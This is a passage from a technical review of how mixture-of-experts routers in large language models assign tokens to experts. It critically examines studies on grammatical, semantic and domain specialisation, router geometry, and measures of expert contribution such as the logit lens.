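If routing depends more on tokens than on topics, it might depend on grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested this on six models using 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens), with each word labelled by part of speech. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that received the most of its tokens and calculated their combined share of its routing. If routing were even, this share would be k/N, where N is the number of experts in the layer.

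They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each expert's mix of parts of speech differed from that of the whole corpus. Finally, they kept the models frozen and trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from its path, the list of experts that processed it in each layer.

| Model | Experts per layer (N) | Chosen (k) | Even share | Share going to the busiest k | Mean divergence | Accuracy from path |
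|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 16 | 4 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

In every model, the busiest experts received far more than an even share. In Phi-3.5-MoE, punctuation was the most concentrated of the four categories with published peaks. In the layer most specialised for punctuation, two of the 16 experts received 84.5% of it, compared with peaks of about 61% for nouns and 62% for verbs. Mixtral showed almost no preference for topics, but it sent half of the routing for a typical part of speech to two of its eight experts.

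An expert that runs often on all kinds of tokens has a higher share for every part of speech. The divergence avoids that problem but is hard to compare between models, because its maximum depends on how often an expert runs. An expert that runs on a quarter of all tokens can have a divergence of at most log 4, while one that runs on an eighth can reach log 8, which is 1.5 times as much. OLMoE's mean divergence is 2.3 times Mixtral's, so the difference in maximums accounts for only part of the gap.

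The path predictions are harder to interpret. Guessing each word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is more accurate than predicting from any of the paths. Antoine and colleagues argue that the path predictions are still good, given that the network isn't given the word. However, they split the data by token, so the same words appear in both the training and test sets. The network could be recognising common words by their paths without learning anything more general about grammar. Splitting the data by word would test this.

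OLMoE's low accuracy may also be partly an artefact of how the experts were encoded. For Mixtral, the network's input was 64 numbers, two for each of the 32 layers, so it seems to have consisted of the experts' index numbers. These are arbitrary labels, and expert 31 is no more similar to expert 32 than to expert 5. Such labels are harder to learn from when each layer has 64 experts, as in OLMoE, than when it has eight, as in Mixtral, and the three models with 60 or more experts have the three lowest accuracies. OLMoE's lower accuracy therefore does not show that its routers contain less grammatical information than Mixtral's.

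### Words with several meanings

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether routers choose experts based only on the current token, in which case "carry" would go to the same experts in every sentence. The study used two DeepSeek, two Mixtral and two Llama 4 models, and 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it doesn't, as with carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. For each pair, the study compared the experts the router chose for the shared word in the two sentences.

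The number of shared experts, o, depends on the model's design, so they corrected it for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Two random sets of k experts, drawn from N, have k²/N experts in common on average. The score is 0 at this level of overlap and 1 when the two sets are identical. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 routed experts, so two random sets have 0.25 experts in common on average. If the router selects five of the same experts both times, the score is (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

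Expert overlap was higher when the word's sense was the same, in all six models (p < 0.001). The difference was generally largest in the middle layers. Another experiment changed only one word in a sentence, for example replacing "glorious" with either "splendid" or "notable". The replacement closer in meaning shared more experts with the original word in all six models.

These results rule out routing by token identity alone, because the word was the same in both sentences of a pair. The gaps are small, though, at a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts, and with 1,000 pairs even a small gap can be highly statistically significant. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, so the first experiment can't fully separate the effect of sense from that of topic. The second experiment avoids this problem because the rest of the sentence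 stays the same.

The prompt may have strengthened the effect. Olson and colleagues asked the model to define the word in context and supplied the start of its reply, which ended with that word. The model is then about to write a definition, so its hidden state has to contain the sense. The router might distinguish senses less clearly in ordinary text. Olson and colleagues also suggest that the effect grows with model size, but they tested only six models from three families, and Llama 4 Scout is an exception.

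### Domain experts in ten models

Two studies from 2026 return to topics and reach opposite conclusions. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* reports a maths expert in every one of ten models, which range from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and from 16 to 512 experts per layer. The test had three steps:

1. Rank the tokens in a sample of maths questions by how strongly they affect the loss, and label the top ones as domain-specific.
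2. Score every expert by how often it runs on the questions and how much it prefers the domain-specific tokens.
3. Multiply the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by three and see whether the model answers more questions correctly.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten answer options per question. Accuracy rose in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. No model needed retraining, but the first step uses gradients, so the method does not rely on counting alone.

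The researchers didn't report what happens when they boost a random expert, or the top expert for another subject. Without such a control, a rise in accuracy shows that the intervention helped, but not that the expert specialises in maths. The sample was also small. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, so the 10% of maths questions used here was probably about a hundred. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for a sample that size is 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be chance, but chance could explain the smallest rises.

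A larger test covered four models and four subjects, this time boosting roughly 1% of the experts. The average gain ranged from 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The largest single gain was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b went from 50.2% to 79.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning brought the same model to 79.8%, and a method that boosts experts associated with "thinking" brought it to 78.0%. Because three such different interventions all added 28 to 30 points, something unrelated to chemistry was most likely lowering the original model's score, such as running out of space before giving an answer.

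Tests of the method's settings raise further doubts. In gpt-oss-20b, the original accuracy on biology was 76.4%. Boosting the 20 highest-scoring biology experts raised it to 78.7%, but boosting only the top five lowered it to 73.6%, and boosting the top ten lowered it to 73.3%. If the score identified biology experts correctly, boosting the top five should help most. Multiplying the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1 to suppress them gave 77.0%, slightly above the original accuracy. Differences of two or three points seem too small to show what these experts do.

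Even if the steering results hold up, they don't show that the experts are exclusive to a domain. The maths score uses only maths questions, so an expert that runs constantly on all subjects, and responds more to informative words than to common ones, could rank first in maths, biology and law.

### A standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *DBES*, argue that such generalists receive most of the router's weight. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and took the k experts with the highest averages. They compared these sets across domains using the Jaccard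 similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either.

The mean similarity was 0.87 in all three models. At that level, two sets of eight experts share about 7.5. Two random sets of eight would share, on average, one expert in OLMoE and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the top six experts were the same in all nine domains. Layer 11 varied more, with nine experts appearing in the top six across the domains, but three of them were there in every domain.

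The "standing committee" is a smaller group within these sets. Candidates must be in the top k for more than 80% of domains, or at least eight of the nine. From these, Wang and colleagues keep the experts with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation between domains. Most committees have one to four members. The most dominant committee, in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has four members that together receive 70.5% of the routing weight. On average, each member receives 36 times as much weight as an expert outside the committee.

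These figures sound more extreme than they are. If the router always picked the same six experts and weighted them equally, any four of them would receive 66.7% of the weight, and each of those four would receive 30 times the average of the other 60 experts. Wang and colleagues also report that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.896 in OLMoE to 0.947 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that larger pools of experts are more centralised. But if k of N experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.875 for OLMoE and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so nearly all of the rise comes from the number of experts. The measures of concentration add little to the main finding, which is the overlap between domains.

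Committee membership is also sensitive to k, the number of experts used per token. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on OLMoE with six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four, 17% remained.

They interpret the committee as a core that handles reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. Their evidence is that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" consistently go to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon are spread over many experts. However, a word counts as consistent only if it repeatedly activates an expert in at least three domains. Most chemical symbols appear in only one or two of the nine domains, so they could hardly have met this criterion however the router assigned them.

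Wang and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 33% and 38%. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. But the errors suggest that suppression damaged the process of giving an answer, as one would expect if these experts handle the end of the prompt. With the committee of layer 26 suppressed, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, whereas a model that had merely lost its knowledge should do about as well as guessing among the four options, which would give 25%.

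### How much of the disagreement comes from measurement

OLMoE appears in both of the 2026 studies and in two of the earlier ones, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The same frozen weights gave four quite different pictures:

| Study | Text | Tokens used | Result for OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | arXiv, GitHub, books, Wikipedia, web text | All | Strong domain preferences on specialised text, near-even use on web text |
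| Antoine and colleagues | English sentences | All | The busiest eight experts take 48.8% of a typical part of speech |
| *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* | Maths questions | All question tokens | Boosting one expert improves accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Exam questions in nine domains | Last token by default | Domains share about 7.5 of their top eight experts |

The two 2026 studies address different questions, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The ten-model study tests whether boosting an expert helps with maths, but does not compare the experts it finds for different subjects. The committee study tests whether different subjects use the same experts. They could both be right if the highest-scoring maths expert were a committee member.

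The committee result conflicts with the domain differences that Muennighoff and colleagues found, probably mainly because of the choice of token. Wang and colleagues measure routing at the last token of each question unless they state otherwise. With a question template, that token may be identical in physics and law, and in both cases the model is about to output an answer option. High overlap is therefore expected at that token, however the router handles the subject matter earlier in the question.

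Load balancing supports this reading. On general web text, each of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer runs on roughly an eighth of the tokens, so no group of eight can dominate the layer on all text. If a few experts dominate on every MMLU domain, they must be much less active on other tokens or other kinds of text. The committee can therefore be "domain-invariant" only within the inputs that Wang and colleagues tested.

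The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text, which has no question template. They used 1,000 texts from C4 in ten languages, sorted into four groups (European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other). They again found small committees, of one to four experts in each of the 14 layers they reported, which suggests the template doesn't explain everything. Under random routing, it would be very rare for any expert to rank in the top six for all four groups.

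But the committees on web text mostly have different members. The web-text committee shares one expert with the MMLU committee in eight of the 14 layers and none in the other six. That is 8 of its 28 members, when chance would give about one, so a small group of experts does seem to be heavily used on both. Wang and colleagues give no Jaccard similarity for this test to compare with 0.87. If they again read only the last token, many of the texts may have ended in a full stop, which would make even unrelated texts look alike. The grouping is also a problem, because "other" consists of English and Russian, and researchers have found experts that specialise by language.

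The breadth of the domains probably contributes too. Physics and law questions in MMLU differ in vocabulary, but both are short exam questions in English, whereas GitHub and arXiv differ from web text in format and punctuation, among other things. Chen and Yao found low overlap between Wikipedia and code when counting all tokens, which fits this explanation. But breadth can't be the only factor, because Mixtral showed little specialisation on domains as varied as philosophy papers and code.

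The training recipe and the number of experts seem to explain the older disagreement about Mixtral better than the newer one. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with global-batch balancing and has many experts, both of which should favour specialisation. Its minimum overlap, 0.53, is lower than in the other two models, but its mean overlap is the same, at 0.87.

Repeating the committee analysis on every question token, excluding the template, would show how much of the overlap is specific to the last position. This needs only one forward pass over MMLU per model. Adding code and scientific papers as domains would separate the effect of the subject from that of the exam format. The web-text check suggests that some overlap would remain, but probably much less than 0.87.

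## Why routing follows hidden states more than topics

Counts show which tokens an expert receives but don't explain why the router sends them there. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) look for the reason in how the router computes its scores. The router multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The topic of a text can affect routing only by changing the hidden states, and the same is true of the word itself, the surrounding sentence, the writer's style and what the model is about to output.

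### A bound on how far scores can differ

Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states of two tokens. Because the router is linear, their scores differ by W(h₁ − h₂). If ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, then

‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Two hidden states that are close together must therefore get similar scores. This holds for any linear map, including an untrained router.

Wang and colleagues refine the bound, using the fact that hidden states are much larger in some directions than in others. Let Π be the projection that keeps only the r largest directions in a sample of text. Splitting h₁ − h₂ into the part that Π keeps and the part it discards gives

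‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The difference between two hidden states' router scores is at most the distance between the states along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch those directions, plus a remainder from all the other directions.

A test of this compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close router scores, but pairs with distant hidden states sometimes did too. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the remainder was negligible with r = 1,200. The actual differences in scores were far below the bound, so the bound does little to predict how differently the router will score two dissimilar tokens.

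The bound also applies only to scores, and a small change in scores can change which experts are chosen. Suppose a router picks two experts and the top three scores are 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. Raising the third score by 0.02 would replace the second expert. Wang and colleagues saw this sensitivity when they kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but for more than 40% of tokens a different expert took sixth place. Some of these changes may only reorder experts that would run anyway, but directions that barely affect the distance between scores can still affect which experts run.

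### Why different hidden states can share experts

Similar hidden states are roughly sufficient to explain similar expert usage. The paper's abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient", but its results show that they aren't necessary.

One reason is that the router has far fewer rows than the hidden state has entries. Mixtral's router has eight rows of 4,096 entries each, so its scores depend on at most eight dimensions of the hidden state. Two hidden states can differ by any amount in the other 4,088 dimensions and still get identical scores. Choosing experts from these scores discards even more information, since adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

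Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, used this to split each hidden state into a part the router can read and a part that cannot affect its scores. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on each part in six models. Information about language, token identity and position was mainly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. That part also predicted the top expert in the next layer with 65% to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the readable part. Information that has no effect on routing in one layer can therefore affect it in the next. The unreadable part has many more dimensions for a probe to use, which probably explains some of the difference.

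### Directions that all tokens share

Hidden states in the same layer usually have something in common. Suppose h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is the shared part and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. The scores are then Wμ + Wξ_i. If Wμ were larger for one expert than for the others, every token would lean towards that expert, and the load-balancing loss would rise. Wang and colleagues show that minimising the loss pushes the router towards

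Wμ ≈ c (1, 1, …, 1)

The shared part then adds the same amount c to every expert's score. This changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so routing depends only on what distinguishes the tokens. The proof considers only a simplified balancing loss and assumes small scores. In real training the prediction loss also shapes the router, so Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be only partial.

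They suggest this could explain why balancing over micro-batches suppresses topic specialists. When a micro-batch contains only code, whatever is typical of code is part of μ.

Trained models offer suggestive evidence that a balancing loss leads the router to suppress the direction that hidden states share. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a loss, hidden states grow more similar with depth, but the router's scores don't grow more similar after layer 11. The router also has little weight along the shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers did not use such a loss, shows no sign of this suppression. But its developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states don't grow more similar with depth, so its router has less to suppress.

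Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, ran a better-controlled comparison by training two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights. One used a balancing loss (and a standard penalty on large router scores) and the other used an adjustable bias. The average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 with the loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 without it. This fits the equation above, because rows with the same component along μ will be similar. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss erodes specialisation, but similar rows don't by themselves show that the router's choices became less specialised, because a component that all rows share cancels out when the router ranks the experts.

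### The same word in different contexts

*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that a token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context, and that this assignment settles very early in training. If this were true in general, a lookup table could replace the router.

Wang and colleagues found otherwise in gpt-oss-20b. They put "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. They suspect that the *OpenMoE* models had not trained for long enough. Their test has only two examples, but in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts in each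 layer. They had it write 851 complete C programs for the same sorting task and compared the experts selected at matching positions in different programs. The similarities below are Jaccard similarities, and random choices would give 0.016.

| Layer | Same token in both programs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

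A similarity of 0.709 means the two sets share about 6.6 of their eight experts, and 0.437 means they share about 4.9. Context therefore matters more after the first layer, but the token remains the stronger influence throughout. All the programs were answers to the same prompt, so the same word would probably share fewer experts across unrelated texts.

### Different solutions to the same question

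If routing followed the content of a problem, different solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking solutions that 60 models had generated for 30 questions from HMMT, a maths competition, and running them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing, then compared these sets using Jaccard similarity.

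Solutions to the same question by different models had a routing similarity of about 60%. Solutions to different questions by the same model were about as similar, and repeated solutions to the same question by the same model were much more similar. This pattern held in every layer. The same three models read all the texts, so the differences come from the texts. How a model writes out its reasoning seems to affect routing about as much as which problem it is solving.

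The 60% similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how many experts each set contains. If a set needed 80% of the experts to cover 80% of the routing, two random sets would have a similarity of 67%. If half the experts were enough, their similarity would be 33%. The comparison between writers and questions is more informative, but it doesn't test whether routing differs between topics, because every text is a solution to a competition maths problem. It does show that a profile based on one model's solutions may not fit another's.

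### Prompts and responses

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a chat model, three kinds of paired prompts: two concepts to explain in the same style, one concept to explain in plain or mathematical language, and maths problems to solve in different languages. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once the model began to write, usage stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others, and the similarity of the prompts didn't predict which pairs would diverge.

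They conclude that routing on the prompt is not a reliable guide to routing during generation. Two larger studies suggest that it is imperfect but still of some use.

In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) scored the experts of three models by how much they contribute to a layer's output. The top quarter of experts for the prompt and the top quarter for the response overlapped by only 57% to 59%, compared with 25% expected for random sets. They then fitted a linear map for each layer to predict the important experts for a response from how often each expert was activated on the prompt. The models kept at least 99% of their accuracy when they generated responses with only the predicted top half of the experts.

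*ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared expert usage during the prompt and the response for 1,000 requests in each of six combinations of model and workload. The correlation averaged 0.69 within a request, against 0.18 when the prompt was paired with the response to another request. The requests covered code, maths, medicine, law and many languages, so they were much easier to tell apart than Ling-mini's closely matched pairs. Even so, a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variance in expert usage during the response unexplained.

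### Unrelated prompts in late layers

Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. While reading them, the model used almost the same experts for both texts in its last layers. As it wrote an answer to the exam question, its expert usage became less like that for the Wimbledon passage.

An ablation shows that this isn't specific to these two texts. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones that ran most often on a single hand-written paragraph. The prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. The loss rose substantially when they also included responses, so the experts that seemed unnecessary during the prompt mattered during generation.

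They hypothesise that the late layers prepare the model's output, and that gpt-oss-20b starts its responses to very different prompts in much the same way. Removing the chat template reduced the convergence, and ERNIE-4.5, a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable convergence. The hypothesis makes most sense for the last token of a prompt, and it is less clear why the hundreds of tokens before it should also share experts.

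Repetition can produce a similar effect in other models. When Wang and colleagues repeated an input up to 12 times, the shared direction in the hidden states grew stronger, and unrelated texts began to use similar experts. Boilerplate or duplicated passages in a dataset could therefore make experts look more general than they are.

### Consequences for profiling

A profile should include complete responses, with separate counts for prompt and response tokens. Otherwise a long prompt can outweigh a short answer, and late-layer experts that matter only during generation can look unused.

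A profile from one kind of text may also say little about another. Kleinegger and Alistarh selected the half of the experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that contributed most on one kind of text, and measured their share of the total contribution on others:

| Experts selected on | Maths | Code | Creative writing | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 93% | 82% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
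| Code | 88% | 92% | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| Creative writing | 54% | 59% | 98% | 79% | 71% |
| Knowledge, English | 54% | 57% | 76% | 95% | 86% |
| Knowledge, Chinese | 52% | 55% | 72% | 93% | 94% |

A random half of the experts would account for 50% on average, so the experts selected on Chinese knowledge questions are barely better than random for maths. But they do almost as well on English knowledge questions as on Chinese ones. With only three prompts per group, small differences mean little, but the gap between maths and creative writing is too large to dismiss. That gap suggests that expert usage depends a good deal on the kind of task, even if routing doesn't distinguish one maths problem from another.

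### What averaging into counts discards

Counting how many tokens of each type go to each expert can miss information that the routing contains. Suppose a model has two layers, with experts A and B in the first and C and D in the second, and each token uses one expert per layer. Nouns go from A to C or from B to D, and verbs go from A to D or from B to C, with each type split equally between its two paths. Every expert receives half of the nouns and half of the verbs, so none appears to specialise. But the pair of experts a token uses always shows whether it is a noun or a verb.

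Real sequences of expert choices contain far more information than this. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp trained a separate decoder to reconstruct text from the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b, without changing that model's weights. The decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the choices at all 24 layers. A simpler decoder that handled each token separately recovered 63.1%. The first decoder could also guess some words from their neighbours, so part of its advantage probably comes from language being predictable rather than from the routing.

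Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the routing choices for one token carry at most 206 bits across all layers. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes less than 18 bits. A table of activation frequencies, by contrast, reduces a text of any length to 768 numbers, one for each expert.

Two tokens with different hidden states can share experts in one layer, but they are much less likely to do so in all 24, because the routers respond to different directions. Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their top-ranked expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Many of the groups contained words with related meanings, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through those nine layers, so two tokens on the same path probably had similar hidden states throughout.

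Keeping the full log therefore preserves information that no analysis can recover from frequencies, but it doesn't make individual experts easier to label. The reconstruction required a decoder trained on 100 million tokens, and the decoder doesn't show what any one expert does.

### Whether specialisation is a myth

Wang and colleagues call expert specialisation a myth in their paper's title, but describe it in their conclusion as crucial for these models' performance. Their evidence supports a narrower claim than the title, that experts often divide the work in ways that don't match the categories people would choose. *RouterInterp* (2026) also finds that routing depends on many features jointly rather than on a single domain.

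The division of text among experts can be meaningful even if its cause is geometric. A linear router's only input is the hidden state, which represents what the model has computed about the text. When Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 maths texts, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and texts with less similar hidden states used less similar experts. A real preference for maths would arise through such differences in hidden states.

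Zhou and colleagues found that differences in vocabulary account for only part of such a preference. When they restricted their analysis to the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in all their groups of text, the important neurons still overlapped much more within a domain than between domains. The gap was 74% to 91% as large as with all tokens.

The late-layer ablation is evidence that the experts are not interchangeable, since removing experts did substantial damage once the text included responses. Ahrac and colleagues also show why a router and its experts should fit together. During training, each token changes a chosen expert's router row and input weights along the same direction, the token's hidden state. In OLMoE, they removed the direction of the router row from the experts' inputs while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as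 much as removing a typical control direction. The experts therefore use the same information that the router uses to select them.

Other studies find meaningful divisions finer than topics. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke the output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B into narrow features and found, for example, separate experts for Java and for front-end web code. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) steered the same model towards the experts that Chinese religious words are routed to. This made English religious words about seven times as likely as steering towards random experts did, although the text the model wrote hardly changed.

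Wang and colleagues also argue that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. This claim seems too strong, because each router reads only a small part of the hidden state. We need to understand only that part to explain why a token reached an expert, although we may need the rest to explain what the expert does with the token.

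## Measuring what an expert writes as well as when it is chosen

A routing log records which experts ran, but not what they added to the computation. An expert may output a vector close to zero, which hardly changes the token's hidden state. To measure an expert's contribution, researchers also have to record its output. This requires hooks on the experts as well as the router, but still only forward passes.

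### The size of a contribution

An expert affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, which is its output multiplied by its gate weight. The contribution size is the length of that vector:

c_i(h) = g_i ‖E_i(h)‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the router gives expert A a gate weight of 0.6 and expert B a gate weight of 0.2. If A's output has length 0.5 and B's has length 10, their weighted outputs have lengths 0.3 and 2.0, so B changes the hidden state nearly seven times as much as A with a third of the gate weight.

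Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, ran every expert on each token, including experts the router had not chosen, to test whether routers favour the experts with the longest output vectors. In Mixtral, the two chosen experts usually had the longest outputs. The link was weaker in DeepSeekMoE and absent in Grok-1, a model from xAI with eight experts per layer. Gate weights alone are therefore not a reasonable substitute for measuring output length, at least outside Mixtral.

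Lo and colleagues also found that output lengths in Mixtral grow with depth, so a contribution of 5 might be large in an early layer and ordinary in a late one. Comparing experts within a layer is safer, as is dividing each contribution by the length of the hidden state it is added to. Unlike activation frequency, contribution size is also informative for shared experts.

The measure has limitations. If two experts write opposite vectors of length 5, both have large contributions but their sum is zero. An expert that writes the same long vector for every token also scores highly, even though its output doesn't depend on the token. Contribution size also doesn't explain why the router chose an expert. In *RouterInterp*, descriptions based on the passages with the largest contributions predicted routing slightly worse than descriptions based on the passages with the highest router scores.

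### Reading an output as a list of tokens

The logit lens gives a rough idea of what an output vector means. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The blogger nostalgebraist showed in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that the same multiplication often gives sensible guesses when applied to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2. Applied to a single expert, it gives

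score of token t = E_i(h) · u_t

The expert promotes the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose vectors have only two entries and an expert outputs (3, 1). If the vectors for "}", "the" and "dog" are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the scores are 6, 1 and −2, so the expert promotes "}" and suppresses "dog".

Halving an expert's output halves all three scores but leaves their order unchanged. An expert whose output is almost zero therefore gets a list of promoted tokens that looks as definite as any other. The lens shows the direction of an output and the contribution size shows how far it moves the hidden state, so it makes sense to report both.

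The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent information in roughly the same way as the last one. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions, but the lens would then return nonsense. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 avoids this because each layer adds to a running sum, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Even so, the lens often returned nonsense for GPT-2's earliest layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. A "tuned" lens did, but it has to be trained first.

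The lens also misses indirect effects. An expert may write information that a later layer uses, without directly making any particular token more likely. A meaningless list of promoted tokens is therefore weak evidence that an expert does nothing, particularly in early layers.

### Routing and functional specialisation in OLMoE

Herbst and colleagues used the lens to compare the tokens experts receive with the tokens they promote. They applied the divergence score described earlier, with 10 to 5,000 vocabulary clusters, to a million tokens in OLMoE. Routing specialisation is the score for the tokens an expert receives, and functional specialisation is the score for the top tokens the lens gives for the expert's outputs.

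Routing specialisation rose in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle ones. Functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers, and by far the highest scores came from the finest clusters. Herbst and colleagues also give scores for three individual experts:

| Expert | What it promotes | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
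|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing braces in LaTeX | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Word fragments that resemble parts of names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks, such as closing a bracket, rather than covering broad domains such as biology. They argue that an expert covering a broad domain would already score highly with 10 clusters. In a summary for the ICML conference, they say that this settles a long-running debate about what experts specialise in.

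Comparing routing with function can mislead because the routing score is based only on which tokens an expert receives, not on the surrounding text. The role-playing-game expert has a low routing score because it mostly receives common words such as "and" and "into". But in the passages where it contributes most, those words appear in discussions of character classes and combat rules. If the router sends it "and" mainly in text about games, its routing is highly selective by subject despite the low score.

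The two scores also use very different sets of tokens. The routing score uses input tokens from running text, where a few common words dominate every expert's count. The functional score uses promoted tokens, which can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, including its rarest entries, so experts have more room to differ. A functional score of 0.35 is therefore hard to compare with a routing score of 0.07, although the name-fragment expert shows that the functional score isn't always higher.

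### Does finer clustering raise the score by itself?

Splitting a cluster in two never lowers the divergence, and raises it unless the expert and the layer divide the cluster's tokens between the two parts in the same proportions. Suppose an expert promotes only closing braces, while the layer on average promotes opening and closing braces equally. The same expert scores 0 if all braces are in one cluster and 0.31 if opening and closing braces are in separate clusters.

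Almost any set of experts would therefore score higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, so the higher scores are not evidence of narrow tasks. A score can still fall slightly between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, because the 5,000 don't fit exactly inside the 1,000. The routing score of the name-fragment expert, for example, falls from 0.186 to 0.176.

The random-expert control, which subtracts the divergence expected by chance, doesn't remove this effect. It rules out high scores that arise only because too few tokens are spread over thousands of clusters. In the brace example, the expert really does differ from the layer, so the control would subtract almost nothing, however many tokens there were.

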